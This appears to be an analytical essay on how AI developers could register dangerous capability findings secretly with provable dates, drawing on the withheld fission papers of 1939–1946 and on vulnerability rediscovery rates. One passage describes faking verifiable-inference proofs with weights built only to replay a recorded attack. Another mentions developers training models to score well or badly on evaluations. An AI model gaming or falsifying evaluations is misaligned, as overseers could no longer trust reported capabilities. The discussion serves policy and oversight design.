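The main danger of a notice about a specific software flaw is the attention it draws. If the notice names the program, attackers know where to look, and AI models have made looking easy. Coercion is a smaller danger because a fix removes most of the secret's value. Two months of secrecy would be far more useful for a software flaw than it was to Google, because it would cover most of a normal 90-day disclosure window. Researchers had suggested zero-knowledge proofs for software flaws before 2026, but according to Babbush and colleagues, they had mainly demonstrated the idea on flaws that were already known.

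All three objections apply to a general method of attack such as Google's circuits. There is no quick defence against such a method, so the circuits would have had to stay secret for years while people all over the world tried to rediscover them. People would also have had reason to threaten the holder for as long as the method worked.

When the claim is a test score, the main problem is that others learn what is possible. A proof that A's model succeeded in 14 of 20 trials can hide the network and the attack tools, but it has to reveal the score. Drawing attention to the capability matters less because other developers already run similar tests. The proof adds little risk of coercion, since a thief would want the model itself, and everyone already knows which company has it.

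Knowing that a training technique works may be worth a great deal to competitors, who can then spend money on the problem with more confidence. They can also try to learn the technique by offering the engineers better jobs, without threatening anyone. A company that wants to keep its technique secret would probably be wise not to prove that it has one.

A notice that shows only a hash avoids most of these problems while it stays sealed, because it gives B neither encouragement nor a clue. The register might still reveal something if it lists who filed and when. Forty notices from A in one week would suggest a breakthrough and give thieves a reason to attack A's computers.

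A could leave its name off the public entry and put it only in the hashed document. But then nobody could count A's notices to check whether it had filed one for every possible answer. The protection also ends once A describes what it hashed. Anthropic's first hashes came with short descriptions, so they had some of the same drawbacks as Google's proof.

### Proving a model's test score

Google's claim was unusually easy to check by program, because it is simple to decide whether a circuit has added two points correctly. A would instead have to prove that its model produced the commands that took over the network. In principle, A could publish a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and attach a zero-knowledge proof to each of the model's outputs. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes such a system, ZK-DeepSeek, for a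 large language model and presents it as practical.

Most recent assessments are less optimistic. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, report that existing methods take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters, and the most advanced models are likely to be much larger. If each of A's 20 trials takes 1,000 queries and each proof takes 300 seconds, the total is six million seconds, or 69 days of computing. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) calls such proofs computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. *Beyond Training* (2026), which reviews methods of governing AI systems in use, found that none of the four vendors it examined offers them.

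Anchuri and colleagues propose a lighter method that cuts the time from minutes to milliseconds. It assumes that models that behave differently also leave different traces in their internal calculations. If that holds for the largest models, the computation required may soon stop being the main obstacle.

A harder problem, set out in *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026), is that a valid proof shows only that some set of hidden weights matches the commitment and makes a model of the declared design give that output. It doesn't show that the weights belong to a properly trained model. A might commit to weights built only to repeat a recorded attack, and so give a valid proof for a false claim about its newest model.

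Secure hardware is an alternative that takes less computation. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a scheme in which the developer sends an encrypted model to a protected part of a processor, and the auditor sends an encrypted test. The hardware checks the model's hash, runs the test and signs a statement of what it ran. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains that this benefits both sides, because the auditor never sees the weights and the developer can't train the model to do well or badly on questions it hasn't seen. People who rely on the result have to trust the hardware's maker, but not either party's computers.

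If A had included the hash of its model in its March notice, the hardware could later confirm that it was testing the same model. This would work best with an auditor's test, but A wants to rely on its own. A signed result from a very easy network would look just as good as one from a realistic network, so someone who understands computer security would still have to examine the network.

### Letting an examiner look

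A could show everything to a few trusted people and have them report their findings. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The company therefore shows the material to evaluators, who publish their evidence and conclusions.

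Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company can't veto what they publish, and *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026) says that these organizations would publish independently, but that OpenAI could redact confidential information and ask for delays. A delay need not harm a priority claim, as long as the report eventually gives the date the assessor saw the evidence.

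An examiner can notice problems that a proof would not reveal. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR read a private version of the same document, which gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". A zero-knowledge proof that 1.97 is less than 2 would have been valid, but only someone who had read the private figures could explain that the public statement gave the wrong impression.

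Brinsa complains that the public got METR's verdict without the evidence. METR has used two practices that help a little. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report says so. Readers still can't see what is missing, but they know whether METR thought it mattered. When METR (2026) revised its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, it published both versions and explained how they differed.

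The examiner's independence is harder to establish. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks such ties would disqualify an accountant from auditing a company. The article appeared a month before Anthropic announced its terms, and the lack of a veto answers part of the criticism. But in a dispute over credit, B would have good reason to reject the word of an examiner who works in A's office at A's invitation.

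Every examiner is another person who could leak the secret, as the patent examiner Zenas Wilber apparently did with Gray's caveat. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and an evaluator who learns about an attack at one company may find it hard not to look for it at the other. Redactions don't help with this, since they control only what the evaluator publishes.

Combining a hash with an examiner seems the best method for A. A could file the hash on 1 March and show the examiner the full record that week. The examiner would compute the hash from that record, compare it with the public one, inspect the network and the logs, and sign a statement for A to keep. When B announced its result in June, A could publish the statement without revealing how the attack worked. B would have learned nothing from A before then, but would still have to decide whether to trust the examiner.

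## Nuclear fission results held back with their dates, 1934 to 1946

Physicists came close to this arrangement in 1939 and 1940, when they feared that Germany would use their research to build an atomic bomb. They sent papers to a journal to establish the date, let trusted colleagues read them, and asked the editor not to print them. The 1939 attempt failed in about a week, but the 1940 attempt kept the most sensitive American work on nuclear fission out of print until after the Second World War.

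### Szilard's secret patent

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis to England, argued for secrecy years before there was much to keep secret. In 1934 he applied for a British patent on a nuclear chain reaction, in which neutrons, uncharged particles from the centre of atoms, would strike other atoms and release more neutrons, which would strike further atoms. Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* that a patent was then the only way a scientist could restrict how others used his work. Szilard persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, warning that the reaction might lead to bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones.

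In 1935 Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They disliked secrecy, suspected that he wanted to make money from patents, and thought his chain reaction would not work.

Szilard's patent described the chain reaction correctly, but he did not know which element could sustain it, and his examples, which used beryllium and carbon, were mistaken. He had correctly suggested uranium in an application of March 1934, but the patent that the British authorities finally published in 1949 omits that passage. Like Bertolus's sealed letter on tungsten filaments, the patent is good evidence that its author had the general idea, but not that he could make it work.

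Szilard nearly gave up the patent just before it became valuable. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw it because he could not find a suitable element. That month, chemists in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium, a process now called fission. Szilard heard the news in January and cancelled his withdrawal by telegram on 26 January, according to a note to his memoirs in *The Intellectual Migration*.

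### The telegram of 31 March 1939

A chain reaction in uranium would be possible only if each fission released enough new neutrons to cause another. On 2 February 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a nuclear research team in Paris. He warned that such a reaction might lead to bombs and said he would cable if the Americans decided to stop publishing. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot describing his own work on fission, but did not mention secrecy.

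Joliot waited some weeks for Szilard's cable, which never came. In March he and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski published their finding that fission releases neutrons. Fermi, Szilard and others at Columbia had found the same thing independently and sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on 16 March. Szilard and his friend Edward Teller then persuaded Fermi, who thought scientists had a duty to publish, to ask the journal to delay publication.

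On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, another refugee physicist, sent Halban a telegram that he and Szilard had drafted. They proposed that authors send papers to journals as usual, but that the journals delay printing until there was no need to fear harmful consequences. Meanwhile, cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts. Weart explains that the journals' role was to certify who had made a discovery first.

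The physicists were trying to limit who could read their results while still having them dated and checked, as they would be in publication. Their arrangement shares more information than a sealed notice does. Under it, Developer B would have received Developer A's method in March and could have built on it. It is also riskier, because every cooperating laboratory holds a copy that it could lose.

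The plan quickly gained support. Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, two prominent British physicists, agreed to help and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep the secret but went along. A rival group in Washington promised to hold back future papers. Szilard's circle also recruited John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly every important American physics paper. The main person they still needed was Joliot.

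### Why Joliot's team refused

Joliot, Halban and Kowarski replied around 5 April that the proposal was reasonable but too late. Science Service, an American news agency, had already reported in February that Richard Roberts's group in Washington had seen neutrons from uranium. Szilard cabled back that these were harmless delayed neutrons, which come out some seconds after fission, and that Roberts's group had promised to cooperate. Joliot answered that he favoured publishing at once.

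Weart sets out several reasons for publishing that members of the team remembered in later years. Joliot believed in open international science. The team also doubted that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented agreement, especially since only two refugees with little standing at Columbia had written to them about it. If others published first, the French would lose the credit and might struggle to raise money for their research into nuclear power. They also doubted that manuscripts circulating in four countries would stay out of German hands.

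The worry about money was reasonable. According to Europhysics News (2009), the team took out three patents in the first three days of May, and Joliot then negotiated with a Belgian mining company, which supplied eight tons of uranium oxide.

On 16 March Science Service made matters worse by mistakenly reporting that the new French result confirmed the one from Washington. Joliot's team had in fact found the neutrons needed for a chain reaction, which Roberts's group had not. Weart thinks the French had very likely read this report and so believed the press was giving Americans credit for their discovery. According to Europhysics News, the French were generally one to three weeks ahead of Columbia. An unprinted paper held by an editor would not have helped against a false report, because its authors could not have corrected the report without revealing what they had found.

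The evidence from the time is less clear about whether concern for credit led Joliot to refuse. On 19 April he wrote to Szilard that he agreed with a pact in principle, but that it would have to include every laboratory likely to work on the subject. He said he was refusing only because scientific journals and newspapers had already explained how fission could release energy. He may not have wanted to tell a competitor that he was worried about money and credit, but the evidence that he was worried comes mainly from what his colleagues said long afterwards.

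Columbia stopped withholding its papers partly because of another false alarm. The decision fell to George Pegram, the head of its physics department. He later told Szilard that he chose to publish because a colleague had found that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, already knew the results. The colleague took this as a sign that the secret was out, but Szilard had told Goldhaber himself, and Goldhaber had promised not to pass it on. The French and the Americans therefore both stopped cooperating partly because they wrongly thought the information had already leaked.

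The *Physical Review* printed the Columbia papers on 15 April. A week later the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and three German scientists wrote to the authorities in Berlin. Weart concludes that the French paper led to officially supported nuclear research in Britain and Germany.

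### The papers held back in 1940

In October 1939 Szilard sent a memorandum, *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future*, to Lyman Briggs, who chaired a new government committee on uranium. Drawing on the earlier failure, he wrote in the covering letter that a young physicist "who has not yet made a name for himself" should not have to give up publication without compensation, and he suggested a special fund to add to such people's salaries. The committee did very little about secrecy, and in April 1940 an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

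By then Szilard had begun holding back his own work. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a paper arguing that a chain reaction would probably work in a structure of uranium and graphite. Tate, the journal's editor, and Mitchell, its publications manager, sent him dated receipts and agreed not to print the paper until he released it (Tate and Mitchell 1940). In April Tate accepted it, subject to some cuts. Besides a dated record, Szilard now had the judgment of an editor who had read the paper and found it worth printing, which a published hash would not have given him.

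Szilard later recalled telling Albert Einstein that he would publish unless the government asked him not to and started to take chain reactions seriously. Einstein passed the warning on, and it reached President Roosevelt. After the uranium committee asked Szilard to wait, he wrote to Tate in May to request a longer delay. An AI company could similarly put pressure on a government by threatening to open its sealed notice.

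Herbert Anderson, a graduate student who worked with Fermi, made the sort of sacrifice Szilard had described. In late April he agreed to hold back his doctoral thesis on how uranium absorbs neutrons, although the printer had already set it in type.

Anderson and Fermi were also measuring how many neutrons carbon absorbs. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more easily, and carbon would be suitable only if it absorbed very few of them. The measurements showed that it absorbed hardly any. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, but he withheld it when Pegram later asked him to.

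That figure may have been the most valuable thing the physicists hid. German scientists made their own measurements later in 1940, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Weart suggests that publishing the correct figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war, though Germany could have failed to build a bomb for other reasons. Developer A's score of 14 out of 20 could likewise be dangerous to publish even if the method stays secret. The carbon figure was also only a number, but the Germans would have learned from it that a cheap approach they had rejected would work.

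In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a copy of his paper on uranium-238, the common form of uranium, which does not readily undergo fission. Turner predicted that uranium-238 would absorb neutrons in a reactor and turn into a new element that fissions readily. That element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, implying that the authorities were arranging to withhold such work, and Turner asked the *Physical Review* to delay publishing his.

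The journal's issue of 15 June then carried a paper by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had made neptunium by bombarding uranium with neutrons, the first step in Turner's process. They had not seen what their work had to do with fission, and they had not broken any promise by publishing it. Somebody who had read both their paper and Turner's could have seen the connection, which suggests that someone other than the authors needs to look for such links. If A and B both filed only hashes, nobody could look for them.

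### Breit's committee

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up a better system that spring. After long talks with Szilard and Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian physicist, he proposed censorship at a meeting of the National Research Council, which advised the government on science. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account the US government published in 1945, editors sent Breit any fission paper they were unsure about. He usually circulated it to a subcommittee of six, including himself, Pegram and Wigner, and then told the editor whether to print it.

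In return for the authors' holding back their papers, Breit wrote to the editors that he expected to publish them eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit. Meanwhile, a limited number of other researchers could read the sensitive papers. The system was voluntary, and within a few weeks it covered all American research on fission.

In an interview, Breit said he called his group a subcommittee on isotopes because he did not want to mention uranium (*Gregory Breit*, Weart, 1975). He left Szilard out because some people were prejudiced against Szilard. The name was a sensible disguise, but anyone who read the journals could tell that something was happening. TIME wrote about the "voluntary censorship" and reported that so little non-secret research remained that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one.

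### How long the papers stayed secret

| Result | Where the dated record was | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Szilard's chain-reaction patent | British authorities, from 1934 | 1949 |
| Szilard's uranium–graphite paper | *Physical Review*, February 1940 | After the war, as a declassified report |
| Discovery of plutonium | *Physical Review*, January and March 1941 | April 1946 |
| Halban and Kowarski's wartime papers | Royal Society, from December 1940 | 2007 |

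The plutonium papers are the best example of the system working as Breit had promised. In January 1941, Glenn Seaborg, McMillan and two colleagues submitted a short letter saying they suspected they had made the new element by bombarding uranium. Seaborg and the two colleagues confirmed it in another letter in March. Both letters appeared five years later, and in 1951 Seaborg and McMillan shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

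Nobody had set a date for releasing the withheld papers. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) reports that in March 1946 Tate sent Edward Condon, the president of the American Physical Society, a list of 18 papers and letters he wanted to print. Condon agreed that further delay would only harm research, but he worried about public hysteria over spies. He sent Tate to Richard Tolman, who had just overseen the declassification of the bomb project's research. Tolman replied that the papers belonged to their authors, and that neither the authors nor the editor had a legal duty to consult anyone, though it would be prudent. By the time Tate wrote to Tolman, it was almost too late to stop publication of the plutonium letters.

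Szilard had less luck with his own paper. In May 1946 he sent Tate a shortened version with new notes, but the editors insisted on printing the text he had originally submitted. Like the binding property of a hash, this rule kept him from improving his claim after seeing how the bomb project had turned out. The editors allowed one correction, to a mistake Szilard had found soon after submitting the paper in 1940. He had rewritten the page and posted a photocopy to himself, and Tate accepted the postmark of 21 February 1940 as evidence of the date. The Army then asked Szilard not to publish for the time being, mentioning objections from the Patent Office, and the journal delayed the paper indefinitely.

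In France, Joliot's team stopped publishing its results when war broke out in September 1939 and deposited a sealed letter with the Academy of Sciences. Halban and Kowarski escaped to England in June 1940 and soon wrote a summary of the team's work, which mentioned the hope that uranium-238 might turn into a new fissionable element. Turner had proposed this in a paper that the *Physical Review* was still holding. McMillan and Abelson's newly published paper may have helped Halban and Kowarski, but withholding Turner's paper evidently did not stop others from reaching the same idea.

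The two men deposited 12 papers with the Royal Society, covering the components of a nuclear reactor and how to make plutonium from uranium. In December 1940, at Blackett's wish, the Society's assistant secretary had one of the papers put in the safe and entered in a register, according to the catalogue record *Letter and memorandum from J D Griffith Davies* (1940). Virginia Mills, an archivist at the Society, writes that it agreed to keep the papers sealed "until conditions allow" their publication. Conditions presumably allowed publication some time after 1945, but no one was responsible for deciding when. Both men had died by the time the physicist Brian Cox broke the seals on 31 May 2007, to mark an anniversary of the discovery of the neutron.

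### What the dates achieved

The journal's dates helped preserve the plutonium team's claim to priority for five years. They also gave Breit something to promise authors, and in 1945 Smyth said he hoped the withheld papers would be published so that their authors could get proper credit. But it is hard to find anyone who agreed to secrecy because of the dates. Fermi deferred to his colleagues, and Turner agreed because Szilard hinted that the authorities were involved.

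The war explains why Breit's scheme of 1940 succeeded and the proposal of 1939 failed much better than the certified date does, since both plans offered scientists one. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory where McMillan worked, told Breit that he would have opposed the idea six months earlier. He agreed because he felt the country was now practically at war, and German troops were then overrunning France. Breit also had the backing of an official scientific body, which Weisskopf and Szilard had lacked when they sent their telegram.

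Joliot's behaviour is also evidence that the war mattered more. The Academy had been dating sealed letters for two centuries, so he could have protected his priority in April 1939 without publishing. He started to withhold results only after France went to war.

Few people were involved, which also helped. Tate could stop most American papers on his own, and Breit could circulate drafts to people he knew. Smyth adds that the committee soon had almost nothing to censor, because war work had absorbed most American physicists. That work also provided some of the compensation Szilard had asked for. Breit believed that many scientists had joined the bomb project for professional reasons, since they could continue their research and prepare for postwar careers.

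### How far the case applies to AI companies

Joliot's team is the closest parallel to a modern AI company, because it had a technology to develop, needed outside money and feared that a competitor would get the credit. In early 1939 only two groups, in Paris and New York, were doing the crucial neutron experiment, and even they could not agree to withhold their results. Agreement among several AI companies would probably be harder, and they have no common enemy comparable to Nazi Germany. They can also announce results on their own websites, so no editor can stop them.

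The American physicists shared their withheld papers with colleagues, and many of them later worked together on the bomb project. But Developer A would not want to send its attack method to Developer B, so it would be asking B to stay silent while offering nothing in return.

A company that wanted its result to help win customers or investors would also have little use for credit that arrived five years later, in 2031. Plutonium was still important in 1946, but A's result might look ordinary within months, since AISI saw Mythos Preview improve within weeks.

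Individual researchers might be easier to satisfy. AI companies can afford to pay them not to publish, as Szilard suggested, but a young researcher whose best work is secret still has little to show the next employer. A company could at least name the researchers in each sealed notice, so that they as well as the company could claim the work when somebody opened it.

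## Matching rival filings, renewal and expiry

A register of sealed notices could compare them with one another, much as the Patent Office compared caveats with later applications. For dangerous AI findings, this would help settle who was first and give some idea of how long a secret is likely to last.

Suppose Developer B files a sealed notice in June instead of announcing its result. If somebody compares it with Developer A's March notice, they learn that two companies reached the same capability within three months, and a third may not be far behind. Developer A is then protecting less by staying silent than it thinks, and the people who defend industrial networks have more reason to hurry.

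The absence of a match would mean much less, because only developers that use the register can produce a match. A criminal group with a model that could take over a power station, for example, would not file a notice about it.

### Why nobody can match plain hashes

A and B would describe the same finding differently, so their hashes would not match. A's record reports 14 successes in 20 trials on its own simulated network, while B's might report 12 successes on another. Even if both companies wrote the same sentence, their nonces would make the hashes different. Without the nonces, someone could guess either record's contents and check the guess against its hash.

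Three totals in Anthropic's ledger of software flaws, including the number of flaws it had reported to software maintainers, were lower on 2 November 2026 than a month earlier. Anthropic explains that it had found that many of its reports described the same bugs. A registrar who held only the hashes would have kept counting each duplicate as a separate flaw.

### Three ways to compare notices

The Patent Office had someone read both documents. A registrar who understands computer security could see that two differently worded reports describe the same attack. The registrar might also notice that two different findings are dangerous together, as Turner's paper on uranium was when combined with McMillan and Abelson's. But the registrar would then hold a collection of the most dangerous methods that AI companies know, which spies would try hard to steal. The patent system's record is not reassuring,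 since Wilber apparently told Bell what was in Gray's caveat and the Office forgot to write to Minard.

An information escrow relies less on anyone's judgment. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) describes it as an arrangement in which people deposit information with an intermediary, who passes it on only under conditions fixed in advance. The paper's main example is sexual harassment. A victim may not want to be the first to accuse somebody, because an unsupported accusation is easy to dismiss. She could instead deposit her complaint with an intermediary, who would send it to the authorities only after receiving a set number of other complaints about the same person.

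People who deposit a complaint don't know whether they are the first. This makes later complaints more credible, because nobody could have copied an earlier complaint that was unpublished. Likewise, if B files a notice of an AI finding in June without knowing about A's notice, the match is some evidence that B reached the result independently, although B might have heard a rumour.

However, the harassment escrow waits for a second complaint, which would be a bad rule for A's finding. The logs of 14 successful attacks are already strong evidence, so defenders would lose three months if the agent told them nothing until B filed. Waiting makes more sense when the evidence is weak. If A's model had succeeded once in 200 trials, A might reasonably suspect a fault in the test, and a similar report from B would make the result harder to dismiss.

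Ayres and Unkovic also warn about "orphaned" deposits, which stay sealed forever because no matching deposit arrives. They would therefore let victims complain directly even after making a deposit. A developer would likewise need to be free to warn people without waiting for a rival to file a matching notice.

Private set intersection is a cryptographic method that does without a reader. Two parties who each have a list can learn which items are on both lists without revealing the others. In a simple version, A and B agree on a public procedure H that turns any entry into a large number. A chooses a secret number *a*, and B chooses a secret number *b*. A takes an entry *x* from its list, raises H(x) to the power *a*, and sends the result to B, who raises it to the power *b*. They do the same in the opposite order with an entry *y* from B's list. That gives them

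H(x)^(ab) and H(y)^(ba),

which are equal if *x* and *y* are the same. If the entries differ, so will the results, except by a negligible chance. The parties do this in a kind of arithmetic in which nobody can practically work backwards to find the secret powers. That is the discrete-logarithm problem again, so a large quantum computer could break this version.

Entries match only if they are identical, so A and B can't use their own descriptions. They need an agreed list of categories, with a code for each. Suppose the list covers 12 areas of danger, with five types of target in each and four levels of success, which makes 240 codes. A dishonest B could enter all 240 and learn every code A has entered. To prevent this, the parties would have to accept only codes that an examiner had signed after seeing the evidence.

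| | Who reads the findings | Can it connect different findings? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrar | The registrar | Yes | One leak could expose every filing |
| Escrow | The agent, unless the filings are only codes | Only if the agent reads them | Filings without a match may stay locked up |
| Private set intersection | Nobody, apart from any examiner | No | A party can enter codes it has no evidence for |

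Private set intersection also reveals a match directly to the two rivals, though it may be better to tell someone else first. It would miss findings too new to have a category, and those could well be the most important.

### Developers A and B file their notices

A and B could combine an escrow with the category codes. On 1 March, after inspecting A's network and logs, the examiner signs a code meaning "takes over a simulated industrial network in at least half of trials". A sends the signed code to the escrow agent, along with the hash of its full record. The agent never receives the attack. It immediately tells the people who protect industrial networks that one developer has reported this capability.

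On 1 June another examiner signs the same code for B. The agent finds the match, tells the defenders that there are now two developers, and tells A and B that someone else has filed in the same category. A then has three months to open the part of its record that contains the score, just as the owner of a caveat had three months to apply for a patent. If A has not done so by 1 September, it loses its claim to have been first.

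The width of the categories would strongly affect which filings match. Suppose the codes divided success rates into three bands: below 50%, from 50% to 74%, and 75% or more. A's 14 out of 20 is 70%, which falls in the middle band. If B's model also had a true success rate of 70%, it would still have about a 42% chance of scoring 15 or more and landing in the top band. Two such models, each tested in 20 trials, would land in the same band only about half the time. With a single threshold at 50%, both would reach it about 97% of the time. A broad category catches more true matches, but it also pairs findings that differ, so the examiners would have to compare the records.

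If the agent tells A and B about the match, each learns that it has a close competitor, which may encourage it to release its model sooner. A company could also file mainly to find out whether anyone else had the result, though an examiner would first have to confirm that the company had the result itself. The agent could avoid both problems by telling only the defenders, but A would then get no warning before B announced. For a dangerous capability, avoiding a faster race should matter more than protecting A's credit, so the defenders should probably hear first.

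### How often someone else finds the same thing

The best measurements of rediscovery come from two 2017 studies of software flaws, which were part of a debate about whether governments should keep flaws secret for spying or have them fixed.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) examined more than 200 exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. The exploits dated from 2002 to 2016 and came from a private source whose researchers kept them secret. Outsiders found and disclosed 0.87% of the flaws in a typical 90-day period, 5.76% in a typical year, and 40% over the whole 14 years.

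*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws, nearly all serious, reported to the makers of four widely used programs. It counted a flaw as rediscovered when two different parties had reported it. The rediscovery rate was 12.7% overall, 21.9% for the Android operating system and 10.8% for the Chrome browser. OpenSSL's rate was much lower, with two rediscoveries among 57 flaws.

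The first version of Herr and colleagues' study, published in July 2017, gave higher figures, which The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* reported as 15% to 20% within a year. But the Chrome team's records had labelled some pairs of reports as duplicates when the same person or Google's automatic testing system had produced both. Herr and colleagues checked the records by hand and published lower figures in October. A rate of 20% is therefore near the top of their revised range, and 12.7% is a better middle estimate.

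If the chance of rediscovery is *r* each year, the chance that somebody rediscovers a flaw within three years is

1 − (1 − r)³.

| Yearly rate | Basis | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | Ablon and Bogart | 16% |
| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues, overall | 33% |
| 20% | Near the top of Herr and colleagues' range | 49% |

The formula assumes that the chance stays the same every year, which is doubtful. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. That suggests the risk falls with time, but Herr and colleagues could count rediscoveries only until the flaw became public, so they would have missed later ones. The 5.7% figure may also be too low, because Ablon and Bogart estimated that a quarter of exploits last no more than about 18 months before the flaw becomes public, although a flaw can become public in ways other than rediscovery.

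The two studies probably found different rates mainly because they observed different people. The researchers who wrote secret exploits may have looked for different flaws, and used different techniques, than people who report bugs to companies. A and B are more like two people reporting bugs in Chrome, because they train similar models and test them for similar dangers, so the higher rates are a better guide to their case.

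### Rediscovery by AI tools in 2026

AI tools have made it much easier to search for flaws, so these rates are probably out of date. Nobody seems to have published a comparable rate for 2026, but there are several suggestive cases.

One example is the OpenSSL flaw that AISLE, which also uses AI to look for flaws, fixed before Anthropic reported it. In his June review, Garrity gave another possible example from Temporal, a program businesses use to run automated processes. The flaw let a user in one part of the system interfere with work in another, and even delete it. The maintainers seem to have released a fix before Anthropic's report reached them. They may have found the flaw themselves or heard about it from someone else.

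Duplicates made up about 23% of Anthropic's ledger by November. They are weaker evidence that rivals may find the same bugs, because one company's models made all the discoveries, so they were not independent. But if one company's models keep finding the same bugs, a competitor's models may well find some of them too.

A delay between finding a flaw and reporting it gives competitors more time to find it too. Garrity calculated in June that Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,596 of its 23,019 candidate flaws in about 60 days, and would need about 2.4 years to get through the rest at that pace. Many candidates will turn out to be mistakes, but he expected other researchers with AI tools to find many of the same flaws in the meantime, and worried that attackers would too. By November, the number of unreported candidates had grown by about half.

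Competitors are almost certain to match a test score like A's within three years. Logan Graham of Anthropic expected other companies to match Mythos Preview in six to 18 months. If competitors match half of such results in the first year and half of the remainder in each later year, they will have matched about 88% after three years. Google's quantum circuits, a general method of attack, stayed secret for only two months.

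### What happens when the term ends

A sealed notice needs a fixed term, after which it expires unless its holder renews it. Renewal extends the secrecy and keeps the original date. The most important choice is what happens if nobody acts before the term ends.

- The notice opens. This is the usual rule for software flaws, which the finder makes public after a set number of days.
- The claim lapses. The content stays secret, but the holder loses some or all of the benefit of the early date, as Meucci lost his right to a warning when he stopped renewing his caveat.
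- The secrecy continues. This is the Academy's rule for its letters, at least for the first 100 years, and it is what usually happens with American secrecy orders.

A lapse is the easiest of these to arrange, because the registrar only has to change an entry. It also does the least for the public, who learn nothing. And it gives A a bad incentive, because if A is about to lose its claim and can't renew it, publishing the attack may be the only way to get any credit.

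Opening a notice is harder because the document can't be recovered from its hash. If only A has the document, A can refuse to publish it. The register can cancel A's claim as a penalty, but then the notice has in effect lapsed. Opening is reliable only if someone else also holds at least the part that will become public.

Ayres and Unkovic call this kind of arrangement a commitment escrow. A patient at an addiction clinic in Denver could write a letter confessing to cocaine use and leave it in the clinic's safe. A doctor, for example, might address the letter to the board that could take away his licence. If a random test later showed the patient had taken the drug again, the clinic would send the letter. Similarly, A could leave its score with the escrow agent, with instructions to publish it on a certain date. The agent would not need the network's design or the attack tools.

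### Anthropic's record on its own deadlines

Software disclosure has the strictest deadlines in common use. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a 90-day limit, which falls in January 2027 to 30 days for newly reported flaws in the two most serious grades and 45 days for other newly reported flaws. Anthropic may extend the deadline by 14 days if the maintainer is making progress. If criminals are already using a flaw, the target is seven days, and Anthropic may extend it by another seven. If the maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic will try to bring in an outside coordinator, but it still plans to publish when the time runs out.

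The policy separates warning people about a flaw from publishing the full technical details. Once a fix exists, Anthropic will normally wait another 30 days before publishing those details, so that people have time to install it. Garrity thought the earlier version was contradictory, because Anthropic promised to share details after 90 days or when a fix came out, whichever was sooner, but also to wait 45 days after a fix. The two rules can work together if they cover different levels of detail, but he was right that the exceptions make the real deadline hard to predict. Anthropic may also change a deadline, for example if a repair is unusually complicated.

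Anthropic started slowly. When Garrity reviewed the ledger nearly three weeks after its launch, Anthropic had not revealed ten findings that were past the 90-day limit, and another 168 were due within 30 days. The ledger listed the same 27 fixed flaws as on the day it opened. Ten is a small number, and some of those findings may have had extensions, but Anthropic had not explained the delay in the ledger.

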